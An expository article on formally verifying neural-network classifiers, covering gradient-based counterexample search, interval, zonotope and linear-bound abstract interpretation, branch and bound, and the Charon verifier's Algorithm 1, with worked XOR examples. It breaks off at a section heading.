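# Combining gradient-based counterexample search with abstract interpretation to verify neural networks

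## What it means to verify a classifier

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, not only on tested examples. Most of the work concerns classifiers, networks that sort an input such as a photograph into one of a fixed number of classes. A change to the photograph that is too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a different answer. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a set of permitted changes, and tries either to find one that changes the classifier's answer or to prove that none exists. Programs that follow the gradient of the network's output are good at finding such changes, and abstract interpretation, a technique from the analysis of ordinary software, is good at proving that there are none. In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) combined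 the two in a verifier named Charon.

### The network and the property

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer applies an affine map, Wx + b, which multiplies the input vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b. The convolutional layers of image classifiers are affine maps too. Between layers, the network applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry of the vector. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single affine map and easy to verify. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the network assigns the input to the class with the highest score.

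A robustness property is a pair (I, K). Here I is the input region, usually a box that contains every input whose entries each differ by at most some small ε from those of one example, and K is the class that the network ought to give throughout the box. The network N satisfies the property if class K has the strictly highest score at every point of I. The margin turns this into a single number:

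F(x) = N(x)_K − max over j ≠ K of N(x)_j

where N(x)_j is the score of class j. A positive margin means that K wins at x. At zero or below, some other class ties with K or beats it, and x is a counterexample. Verification therefore asks whether the minimum of F over I is greater than zero.

Anderson and colleagues give an example network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units h₁ = max(x − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(2x + 1, 0), and two classes with scores 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 for class 0 and −h₁ + h₂ + 2 for class 1. At x = 0 the scores are 2 and 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 1 for the first), so the network outputs class 1. Subtracting the class 0 score from the class 1 score cancels h₂ and gives class 1 a margin of 1 − 3h₁. This margin is 1 up to x = 1, then falls, reaching zero at x = 4/3. The property that every input in a region is assigned class 1 therefore holds on [−1,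 1], where the minimum margin is 1. It fails on [−1, 2], because at x = 2 the scores are 8 for class 0 and 6 for class 1.

### Bounds from above and below

Refuting the property on [−1, 2] took one evaluation, at x = 2, which anyone can repeat, while proving it on [−1, 1] took an argument about infinitely many points. Testing every input is infeasible even though computers store only finitely many numbers. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) counted more than 10^1154 possible images when an adversary may slightly brighten 84 pixels in one image of a handwritten 8.

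Computing the exact minimum margin is NP-complete in general, so a verifier works with bounds on it instead. The margin at any point of the region is an upper bound, since the minimum cannot be higher than a value the network attains. If that upper bound is zero or less, the point is a counterexample and the property is false. Lower bounds come from over-approximation, in which the verifier computes a simple set that contains every output the network can reach on I and usually some it cannot. The smallest margin in this set is at most the true minimum, so if it is positive, the property is proved. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) recounts a series of lower bounds that researchers have proposed because they take less computation than the exact minimum.

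The method that needs the least computation tracks one interval per quantity, but its bounds can be loose. On [−1, 1] in the small network, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 3, so the score of class 0 lies between 1 and 4 and the score of class 1 between 2 and 5. The worst combination gives a margin of 2 − 4 = −2, although the true minimum is 1, because the intervals treat the two scores as independent when both rise and fall with h₂. Evaluating the network at x = 0 gives a margin of 1, so the minimum is at most 1. These bounds place the minimum between −2 and 1, which leaves its sign undetermined, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

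A verifier can give three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes as 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for inconclusive. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. An attack, which searches for a counterexample by optimisation, is an unsound verifier if we treat its failure to find one as a proof. For example, on [−1, 2], a gradient search that starts at x = 0, where the margin is flat, never moves and misses the counterexample at x = 2.

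A complete verifier settles every instance correctly, given enough time. The interval calculation above is sound but incomplete, because it leaves a true property undecided. Papers define completeness differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a method complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Under that definition, an attack that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete but unsound. *E-Globe* (2026), which presents a verifier that gives up completeness for speed, uses the stricter definition above, in which every instance ends in a correct proof or a real counterexample.

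Numerical search rarely lands exactly on a boundary, so δ-completeness allows a small error. If a δ-complete verifier does not prove the property, it returns an input whose margin is at most a chosen small number δ. For example, take δ = 0.1 and the region [−1, 2]. A verifier that returned x = 0, where the margin is 1, would fail the requirement. Returning x = 1.32 would meet it, because the margin there is 0.04, even though the network still classifies that input correctly. The notion comes from Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, who wanted a standard that numerical solvers could meet. Their answer "unsatisfiable" is exact, while "δ-satisfiable" may mean that the formula is only close to being satisfiable. For a classifier, this means that a proof is exact, but a reported violation must be confirmed by checking the sign of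 its margin.

Soundness in this sense concerns the network as a function on real numbers, and a proof of it does not automatically carry over to the deployed program, which uses floating-point arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, for example, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when computed from left to right, and 1 if the subtraction comes first. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such details of the computing environment, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of the deployed version correctly.

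### Branch and bound

When the bounds do not determine the sign of the minimum, a verifier can split the problem and try again on each part. Branch and bound does this systematically. It originated in optimisation in 1960, and Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several existing verifiers were special cases of it.

The verifier keeps a list of undecided subproblems, starting with the original problem. It takes a subproblem from the list, splits it into parts that together cover it, and computes bounds on the margin for each part. It discards any part with a positive lower bound, because that part cannot contain a counterexample. A point with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample and ends the search. Undecided parts go back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds throughout the region,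 because the discarded parts cover it. Bunel and colleagues note that heuristic methods are good enough for the upper bound, since any point in the region provides a valid one. An attack can therefore supply the upper bound. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe the combination of case splitting and bound computation as the basis of most modern verifiers.

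One way to split is to cut the input box. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, two hidden units, a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the output y = −a − b. The claim is that y > −5, so y + 5 serves as the margin. The margin's true minimum is 1, since y never falls below −4.

Interval bounds on the full box allow a and b to both reach 4 at the same time, which gives a lower bound of −3 on the margin. Splitting the box at x₁ = 0 raises this bound to −1. In the left half, x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, so a is at most 2 while b can still reach 4, and the right half has the same bound by symmetry. Splitting both halves at x₂ = 0 gives four squares. In two of them, one unit is always zero and the other is at most 4, and in the other two, each unit is at most 2. The lower bound is now 1 on every square, which proves the claim.

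The other way is to split on a neuron. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) defines a ReLU as ambiguous over a region if the lower and upper bounds on its input have different signs. The verifier splits such a unit into an active case, where it passes its input on unchanged, and an inactive case, where it outputs zero. The unit is linear in both. If a is active in the toy network, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, which forces b to zero and gives y ≥ −4. If a is inactive, only b remains, and again y ≥ −4. Two cases are enough where the input cuts needed four boxes, provided that the bounding method uses the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 when it bounds b, which plain intervals do not.

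Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a single affine map and the remaining question is easy. But *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n activation patterns. The method therefore depends on discarding most branches early and on finding ReLUs whose input sign the bounds already determine.

Splitting the input region works with any activation function, including smooth ones such as tanh, while splitting on neurons gives a complete verifier only for piecewise-linear networks, according to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). But the number of boxes produced by input splitting can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and halving the range of every pixel just once produces 2^784 boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided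 Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits only on ReLUs for this reason. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs but often inadequate on large networks. Charon splits the input region, which matters when comparing its results on images.

Better bounds can also make splitting unnecessary. An earlier verifier, Planet, encloses each ambiguous ReLU in the smallest convex region that contains its graph. In the toy network, this yields a + b ≤ 4 and proves the claim without splitting. (Bunel and colleagues give the resulting bound on y as −3, but the correct bound is −4, which the network reaches at x₁ = x₂ = 2.) Such bounds require more computation, so a verifier has to choose between computing them and splitting for each subproblem.

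### Attacks and proofs before Charon

Gradient-based counterexample search and abstract interpretation developed largely separately. On the search side, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimisation procedure to find tiny changes that made image classifiers err, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random sampling had little chance of finding them. On one digit classifier with two hidden layers, optimised changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image, whereas random noise of size 0.1 caused none, so testing with that noise would have missed the problem.

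The proof tools came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. *Reluplex* (2017) extended an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic, to handle ReLU constraints, and applied it to networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Gehr and colleagues then used abstract interpretation to analyse convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, far more than the exact solvers of the time could handle. Their method was incomplete, meaning it could fail to prove a property that was true. Anderson and colleagues saw attacks and proof methods as complementary, because attacks find violations quickly but give no certainty when they fail, while the proof methods were either incomplete or too slow.

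*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) presented Sherlock, a tool that combined gradients with proof before Charon did. Sherlock computes the range of a network's output. To find the maximum, it follows the gradient upward until it makes no further progress, then uses an integer-programming solver to check whether any input gives a value higher by at least a tolerance δ. If the solver finds one, the climb resumes from there; if not, the current value plus δ is a proven upper limit. Where Sherlock runs an exact solver on the whole input region, Charon uses abstract interpretation. Charon also adds a learned policy that uses the point where a failed attack stopped to choose the abstraction and how to split the input region next.

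Evidence about whether such a combination works varies in how broadly it applies. A theorem covers every network and region that meet its assumptions, but a guarantee that a search will end does not show that it will end in a practical amount of time. Experiments by a tool's own developers measure time on real networks, but the developers also choose the networks, the competing tools and the time limit. Measuring how much the attack or the learned policy contributes requires removing or replacing that part and running the rest again, and a result from one verifier may not hold in another. Competitions such as VNN-COMP, the main contest for neural network verifiers, run competing tools under common rules, but they rank whole programs and cannot isolate the effect of one component. The tools can also all give the same wrong answer. Instances whose answer is known in advance, for example because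 their builders planted a counterexample, can expose such errors.

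## How gradients find counterexamples and abstraction rules them out

An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, and abstract interpretation gives a lower bound. Anderson and colleagues illustrate Charon with a network small enough to work out both by hand. It computes XOR, the function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden units and two scores:

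h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

N₀ = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂

N₁ = h₁ − 2h₂

At (0, 1) and (1, 0) the score of class 0 is 0 and that of class 1 is 1, and at (0, 0) and (1, 1) it is the other way round. The property to verify is that the network assigns class 1 to every input in the square [0.3, 0.7]², where both x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The margin is

F = N₁ − N₀ = 2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1

and it depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, which runs from 0.6 to 1.4. Up to s = 1, h₂ is zero and the margin is 2s − 1, which rises from 0.2 to 1. Beyond s = 1 the margin is 3 − 2s, which falls back to 0.2. The minimum is therefore 0.2, at the opposite corners (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), and the property is true.

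### Projected gradient descent

Charon searches for counterexamples with PGD. In its usual form for box-shaped regions, PGD starts at some point x in the input region and repeats the update

x ← clip(x − t · sign(∇F(x)))

Here ∇F(x) is the gradient, which lists the margin's slope with respect to each input. Backpropagation computes it with about as much computation as a few evaluations of the network. The sign function replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0, and t is the step size. The clip operation is the projection, which moves any coordinate outside its permitted range to the nearest end of that range. Every clipped point lies in the input region, so PGD can stop as soon as the margin is zero or less.

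A signed step uses only the signs of the slopes and discards their sizes. If the margin were affine, its minimum over a box would lie at a corner, and the signs would be enough to determine which one. The step moves toward that corner, changing every pixel by the full step size, even where the slope is small. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes one large signed step. PGD takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time, because the slopes of a ReLU network change whenever a unit switches on or off.

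Suppose PGD starts at (0.45, 0.5) in the XOR example, with t = 0.1. The margin there is 0.9 and both slopes are 2, so the first step leads to (0.35, 0.4), where the margin is 0.5. The second step leads to (0.25, 0.3), which PGD clips to (0.3, 0.3), where the margin is 0.2. Further steps change nothing. If the search starts where s is greater than 1, both slopes are −2 and it ends at (0.7, 0.7), where the margin is also 0.2. PGD has found the exact minimum, but the run doesn't prove this, because it would have ended at the same point with the same margin if there were a counterexample elsewhere in the region.

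Widening the region to [0.3, 0.9]² creates such a case. The margin at (0.9, 0.9) is −0.6, so the property is now false, yet a search from (0.45, 0.5) still stops at (0.3, 0.3) with a margin of 0.2. This corner is a local minimum, where every small move into the region raises the margin.

The standard remedy is to restart PGD from several random points. In the widened square, every start with s > 1 leads to the counterexample, and these starts make up 7/9 of the area. A single run therefore misses it with probability 2/9, and three independent runs all miss it with probability about 1%. But for a real network, nobody knows in advance what fraction of starting points leads to a counterexample, and it may be so small that PGD is unlikely to find one in any practical number of restarts.

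The search can also fail where the margin is flat, because a slope of zero makes the signed step zero. The margin of a ReLU network is flat wherever the units that could change it all output zero. This is why the search never moved in the one-input network of the previous section. In that network, a random restart on the region [−1, 2] succeeds only if it lands above x = 1, which happens one time in three.

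The step size and the choice of rival class can also make the search miss counterexamples. A large step can jump over a narrow set of them. If the steps are small, the search may run out of iterations before it reaches the set. When there are more than two classes, the gradient of the margin accounts for only one rival class, the one with the highest score at the current point. Following this gradient can lead away from inputs where a different rival would win, so attacks often run a separate search for each rival class.

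### Search without gradients

Other attacks treat the network as a black box and need only its outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such entrant, SobolBox. It first evaluates the network on a Sobol sequence, a series of points that covers a box more evenly than random draws do. If it finds no counterexample, it selects areas around the points with the highest and lowest outputs. It refines these with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate points towards the best points found so far, and with a local optimiser. Finally, it searches around the resulting optima.

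Zero slopes do not affect this kind of sampling, but it scales poorly with the number of inputs. In the widened XOR square, a uniformly random point is a counterexample with probability 1/8, whereas a PGD run from a random start finds one with probability 7/9. The gap grows quickly with dimension. If a counterexample required all 784 pixels of a digit image to lie in the upper half of their ranges, a random sample would hit it with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, while a signed gradient step can move all the pixels in the right direction at once. SobolBox also cannot handle more than 21,201 input dimensions because of how it constructs the sequence.

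SobolBox sometimes reports a property as proved because the range of outputs it has computed contains no violation. Ladner and colleagues quote its developer's description of these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The computed range is an under-approximation because it comes only from inputs the tool has tried, and the network may produce outputs outside that range on other inputs.

### Abstract interpretation

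A proof has to cover all the inputs, and abstract interpretation does this by evaluating the network on sets. The verifier encloses the input region in a member of the chosen abstract domain, such as a box, and replaces each layer with an abstract transformer. An abstract transformer takes a set containing all possible inputs to the layer and returns a set containing all its possible outputs. The final set therefore contains every combination of scores that the network can produce on the region. The smallest margin in this set is the lower bound, which is looser when the set includes outputs that the network cannot produce.

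The abstract domain determines how much larger the computed set is than the true set, and how much computation the analysis takes. An affine layer combines quantities that usually depend on the same inputs, so a domain that does not track this dependence produces sets that are too large. A ReLU bends the set at zero, and a domain of flat-sided convex shapes cannot represent the bend exactly.

### Intervals

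The interval domain stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every quantity. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. The highest possible value uses the opposite bounds. The ReLU rule turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

On the XOR region, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.6, 1.4], so h₁ does too. The input of h₂ lies in [−0.4, 0.4], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.4]. The lowest margin that these intervals allow is

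2 · 0.6 − 4 · 0.4 − 1 = −1.4

which is far below the true minimum of 0.2 and proves nothing. To reach −1.4, h₁ would have to be 0.6 while h₂ is 0.4. The first requires x₁ + x₂ = 0.6 and the second requires x₁ + x₂ = 1.4.

In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Serre, Müller and colleagues describe the interval domain as exact on ReLUs and approximate on affine layers. The example fits this description because the interval [0, 0.4] is exactly the range of h₂, and the error appears only when the last layer combines h₂ with h₁ as if they were independent.

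A verifier can avoid some of this error without extra computation by making the margin the output of the last affine layer, instead of bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting. In the one-input network of the previous section, this cancels h₂ and raises the interval bound on [−1, 1] from −2 to the exact value of 1. It does not help in the XOR network, where the subtraction cancels neither hidden unit.

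Serre and colleagues give the time complexity of interval analysis as O(LN²) for a network with L layers of N neurons, which is the same order as evaluating the network on one input. A verifier can therefore run it on a very large number of small boxes. Agate, another entrant described by Ladner and colleagues, does this by splitting the input region and bounding each part with intervals, while running an attack in parallel.

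### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep track of shared dependence. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknowns that each range over [−1, 1]:

x = a₀ + a₁η₁ + a₂η₂ + … + aₚηₚ

Two quantities that contain the same symbol vary together. Geometrically, a zonotope is a convex shape with flat sides that is symmetric about its centre. Affine layers cause no loss of precision, apart from rounding, because a weighted sum of such expressions has the same form.

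The choice of abstraction can matter even for the input set. Gehr and colleagues considered all the images that FGSM produces from one handwritten 0 at attack strengths from 0 to 0.3. Since FGSM adds a multiple of one fixed noise pattern, these images form a line segment, which a zonotope with a single noise symbol represents exactly. A box around the segment would also contain every image in which the pixels change independently within the same ranges. Using zonotopes, Gehr and colleagues proved that one defended network classifies the whole segment correctly, while an undefended network classified the image at strength 0.3 as a 9. The proof covers only this attack on this image, not every change of the same size.

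Only an ambiguous ReLU, whose input z can be both negative and positive, needs an approximation. For this case, l < 0 < u, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced the rule that their verifier DeepZ uses. It encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines, which together with the limits l and u form a parallelogram. Among all the slopes that make such a parallelogram sound, the rule picks the one with the smallest area. The output becomes

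λz + μ + μη_new, where λ = u / (u − l) and μ = −ul / (2(u − l))

and η_new is a fresh noise symbol that stands for the unknown position between the two lines. Because the expression still contains z, the output stays linked to everything that z depends on.

On the XOR region, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.2η₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.2η₂. The sum is 1 + 0.2η₁ + 0.2η₂, which is always positive, so h₁ equals it exactly. The input of h₂ is z = 0.2η₁ + 0.2η₂, with l = −0.4 and u = 0.4. The rule gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, hence

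h₂ = 0.1 + 0.1η₁ + 0.1η₂ + 0.1η₃

When the last layer forms 2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1, the terms in η₁ and η₂ cancel, and the margin becomes

F = 0.6 − 0.4η₃

Since η₃ lies between −1 and 1, the margin is at least 0.2. This proves the property, and here the bound equals the true minimum.

The proof depends on the slope. With λ = 0, the parallelogram is the rectangle that allows any h₂ between 0 and 0.4, regardless of z. This is sound but has twice the area, and the lower bound on the margin is −1.4 again. The slope λ = 1 gives the same bound. Minimising the area is only a heuristic, because the smallest parallelogram for one ReLU need not give the best bound on the final margin. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope instead, but found that this took too much computation, and it would require treating the neurons of a layer together.

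The number of noise symbols determines the running time. The rule takes time proportional to that number, and every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds another symbol. Each affine layer then multiplies its weight matrix by the coefficients of all the symbols collected so far. If every ReLU adds a symbol and there are at most N inputs, the total running time grows as L²N³.

Larger input regions make the analysis slower and less precise, because more ReLUs can receive both positive and negative inputs. Singh and colleagues tested a convolutional digit classifier with 34,688 hidden units, trained with a defence called DiffAI. DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of the test images when each pixel could change by 0.1, for 79% at 0.2, and for 37% at 0.3. The average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. Some of the unproved images may have had real counterexamples, so the fall in the percentage proved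 may overstate the loss of precision. On a larger network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ again reached 97% at 0.1, in 133 seconds on average.

DeepZ also accounts for its own rounding errors. It stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, and adds a term for the effect of evaluating sums in different orders.

Zonotopes remain in use. Among the 2026 entrants, CORA propagates batches of them on a GPU, and PyRAT combines several variants of the zonotope domain.

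### Why plain zonotopes fail in Charon's example

Anderson and colleagues use the same property in their example, but their zonotope analysis fails, and Charon has to split the region to prove it. The weights they print for the XOR network match the formulas above, so the network does not explain the difference. They print no bound for the failed attempt, but they describe a different rule for the ReLU step from the one in DeepZ.

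Charon's paper builds on AI2, the verifier of Gehr and colleagues, which treats a ReLU as a choice between two affine maps, one for when it is active and one for when it is inactive. The abstract version cuts the zonotope at zero, applies the matching map to each piece, and joins the results by enclosing them in one zonotope. The same scheme covers max pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small patch of an image, with one case for each value that could be the largest.

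In the XOR network, the cut leaves two line segments in the plane of h₁ and h₂, one from (0.6, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (1, 0) to (1.4, 0.4). The margin is at least 0.2 on both, so the cut has lost no precision. The join does lose precision, and its result depends on how an implementation builds the enclosure, because two zonotopes generally have no unique smallest zonotope around them.

One common join keeps a noise symbol in a quantity only to the extent that it occurs in both pieces. On the first segment, h₂ is always zero and contains no symbols, so the joined h₂ loses η₁ and η₂ and can vary freely between 0 and 0.4. The enclosure is then the rectangle with h₁ in [0.6, 1.4] and h₂ in [0, 0.4], and the margin at its corner (0.6, 0.4) is −1.4. With this join, the zonotope analysis gives the same bound as intervals. The minimal-area rule must also add area, but its parallelogram extends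 towards values of h₂ that are too low, where the margin is higher.

Another example in Charon's paper supports this explanation, because there Anderson and colleagues do print a point of the joined zonotope. For inputs in [0, 1]², the hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) and h₂ = 3x₂ + 1, and the margin of the required class is 4.2 − 2h₁ − 0.1h₂. The joined zonotope contains a point at which both classes score 1.2, so the analysis cannot prove the property. The minimal-area rule, with l = −2 and u = 2, replaces h₁ with 0.5(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) + 0.5 + 0.5η, and the margin becomes

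2.1 − x₁ + 2.7x₂ − η

Its minimum of 0.1, reached at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and η = 1, proves the property. So the claim that plain zonotopes fail is true of the cut-and-join rule but not of zonotopes in general.

Singh and colleagues compared the two rules on a digit classifier with 610 hidden units and found AI2 slower and significantly less precise than DeepZ. Three of DeepZ's five developers had also worked on AI2, so this was a comparison with their own earlier method. The choice of rule also affects how to interpret Charon's results, because a verifier with a looser ReLU rule has to split more often and so benefits more from a good splitting policy.

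### Bounded powersets of zonotopes

The verifier doesn't need the join if it keeps the two pieces separate. In a powerset domain, the abstract element is a collection of zonotopes whose union contains the reachable set. The verifier has to prove the property for each zonotope.

Two zonotopes are enough for the XOR region, one for z ≥ 0 and one for z ≤ 0. In the first, h₂ equals z and the margin is 1 − 2z. In the second, h₂ is zero and the margin is 1 + 2z. Since z lies between −0.4 and 0.4, the margin is at least 0.2 in both. Anderson and colleagues show that two zonotopes also suffice to prove their other example, where the joined zonotope contained a tie.

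Without a limit, the number of zonotopes could double at every ReLU whose input can have either sign, and the analysis would become an enumeration of activation patterns. AI2 therefore bounds the number of zonotopes. Once the verifier reaches the bound, it has to join some of them, which loses precision as described above. Keeping k zonotopes takes roughly k times as much computation as keeping one, not counting the cuts and joins. Cutting can also lose precision, because the part of a zonotope on one side of a plane is usually no longer symmetric, so the verifier has to enclose it in a somewhat larger zonotope.

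For each region, Charon's verification policy chooses an abstract domain by picking intervals or zonotopes as the basic shape and limiting how many can be used. A small limit may leave the property unproved, while a large one may use up all the available time on a region where a single zonotope would have been enough to prove the property.

### Linear bounds

A further family of methods stores two affine functions for each neuron, one that never exceeds its value and one that never falls below it. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, presented as an abstract domain, belongs to this family, and so does CROWN. For a ReLU whose input z can have either sign, the bounds are

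αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) states the rule in this form, but with u + l in the denominator by mistake. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. In a zonotope, the two lines must be parallel, but here the lower line can have a different slope, such as 0 or 1, each of which fits one half of the graph exactly.

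The verifier bounds the margin by back-substitution, working backwards from the output. It starts by writing the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. It then replaces each unit with its lower line if the unit's weight is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. This can only decrease the expression, so the result is still a lower bound, now in terms of the previous layer. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The expression is then an affine function over a box, and the verifier computes its minimum by setting each input with a positive weight to the low end of its range and each input with a negative weight to the high end.

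In the XOR network, h₁ equals 1 + z, and h₂ has the negative weight −4, so its upper line applies: h₂ ≤ 0.5z + 0.2. Substituting both gives

F ≥ 2(1 + z) − 4(0.5z + 0.2) − 1 = 0.2

The terms in z cancel before the verifier chooses an endpoint of any range, so the bound is 0.2 everywhere in the region and proves the property. The bound doesn't depend on the lower line of h₂ or on α.

Back-substitution needs lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the input to every ReLU, and DeepPoly makes a separate pass back to the network's input to compute each bound. Serre and colleagues therefore give its time complexity as O(L²N³). They describe DeepPoly as exact on affine layers and approximate on ReLUs, the reverse of interval analysis. The approximation errors accumulate with depth because loose bounds in an early layer leave the sign of the input uncertain for more ReLUs in later layers, and those ReLUs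 must also be approximated.

Serre and colleagues' own tool, GPUPoly, reduces the computation by combining the two methods. It runs the faster interval analysis first, and if this determines the sign of a ReLU's input, it skips the back-substitution for that unit where possible. Serre and colleagues report the same precision as DeepPoly and much shorter running times on most networks, but GPUPoly took as long as DeepPoly on networks trained against PGD attacks.

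Linear bounds and zonotopes can be equally precise in practice. DeepZ proved the same share of properties as Fast-Lin, a linear-bound method that also uses parallel lines, and was up to 2.5 times faster.

### Tuning the relaxation with gradients

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound lower line, so a verifier can choose the value that gives the best bound. DeepPoly and CROWN set α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. α-CROWN instead optimises the slopes by gradient ascent on the lower bound.

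The XOR network needs no tuning for the original property, but it does for a related one. Suppose the claim is that the margin F stays below 1.5 on [0.3, 0.7]². Its true maximum is 1, so the claim holds with 0.5 to spare. Proving it requires a positive lower bound on

1.5 − F = 2.5 − 2h₁ + 4h₂

Now h₂ has a positive weight, so the lower line h₂ ≥ αz applies, and the expression is at least 0.5 + (4α − 2)z. Over the range of z from −0.4 to 0.4, the smallest value of this is

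0.5 − 0.4 · |4α − 2|

The bound is −0.3 at both α = 0 and α = 1, so neither value proves the claim. At α = 0, the bound rises at a rate of 1.6 as α increases. One gradient step from there with step size 0.25 moves α to 0.4 and raises the bound to 0.34, which proves the claim. At α = 0.5, the bound reaches the true minimum of 0.5.

Like PGD, α-CROWN follows a gradient and clips the result to a permitted range, which is [0, 1] for a slope. PGD changes the input to lower the margin, and the margin at any input it tries is an upper bound on the minimum. α-CROWN instead changes the slopes to raise a lower bound on the minimum, which is valid for every choice of slopes it tries. Stopping too early or at a poor local optimum can therefore leave the property undecided, but it cannot produce a false proof.

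Charon optimises over inputs, whereas α-CROWN uses gradients to adjust the abstraction itself. A network has many more slopes than the XOR example, because each ReLU with an uncertain sign can have its own α, and a different one for each bound the verifier computes. Ladner and colleagues describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN jointly optimises the bounds on the intermediate and final layers. Tighter intermediate bounds can fix the sign of later ReLUs, which removes their approximation error. But every gradient step requires a new bound computation and a backward pass through it, so ten steps take more than ten times as much computation as CROWN alone.

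Tuning the slopes cannot remove all the error, because lines that bound one ReLU at a time have limited precision. Multi-neuron relaxations are tighter because they add constraints that involve several ReLUs together, but generating these constraints for the whole network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz generate them only for a small set of neurons, chosen with the heuristics that branch and bound uses to decide where to split. In their experiments on fully connected digit classifiers, adding this method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more instances and reduced its running time by 17%.

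SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that one of the organisers entered in VNN-COMP 2026, searches for a counterexample with PGD, then tries to prove the property with CROWN, and then with α-CROWN. If all three fail, it reports the instance as unknown. It does not split the problem or use the point where PGD stopped to guide the proof attempts.

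## How Charon alternates attack, proof and splitting

Like SuperSimple, Charon first attempts an attack and then a proof. If both fail, it splits the input region in two and repeats the procedure on each part. Its verification policy determines the abstract domain and the split each time.

### Algorithm 1

Anderson and colleagues write the method as a recursive procedure, Algorithm 1. It takes a network N, an input region I, a required class K and a verification policy, and it returns either "verified" or a counterexample. With F for the margin, its steps are:

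1. Minimise F over I with PGD. Let x* be the resulting point.
2. If F(x*) ≤ 0, return x* as a counterexample.
3. Let the policy choose an abstract domain, given N, I, K and x*.
4. Run abstract interpretation on I in that domain. If it proves the property, return "verified".
5. Let the policy cut I into two parts, I₁ and I₂, given the same information.
6. Run the whole procedure on I₁. If the result is a counterexample, return it.
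7. Run the whole procedure on I₂ and return the result.

Charon attacks first because no proof exists for a region that contains a counterexample, and analysing it would waste time. The entire search ends if step 2 finds a counterexample, whereas a proof in step 4 covers only the current box.

The procedure is a depth-first form of branch and bound, and its list of undecided parts consists of the second halves still waiting for step 7. Each call to Algorithm 1 starts a new attack and a new analysis without using bounds from earlier calls, even though the analysis of the parent box, which contains the new box, has already bounded every neuron.

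A search that proves a property with k cuts examines 2k + 1 boxes. It runs an attack and an analysis on each box. All the attacks fail, and so do k of the analyses. With 1,000 cuts, the search runs 2,001 attacks and 2,001 analyses. The policy can therefore save time by reducing the number of cuts needed or by choosing a faster domain where it is precise enough.

A poor policy can waste time but cannot make Charon report a false property as proved, because Charon reports "verified" only when a sound analysis proves the property on boxes that cover the region. Anderson and colleagues can therefore learn the policy from data without proving that its choices are good.

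The boxes are independent, so Charon analyses them in parallel on as many threads as the machine provides. It uses the existing ELINA library for abstract interpretation.

Algorithm 1 as written can run forever, because PGD may keep missing a counterexample no matter how small the boxes become. Anderson and colleagues fix this by replacing the test in step 2 with F(x*) ≤ δ, a change discussed in the next section.

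### A run on the XOR network

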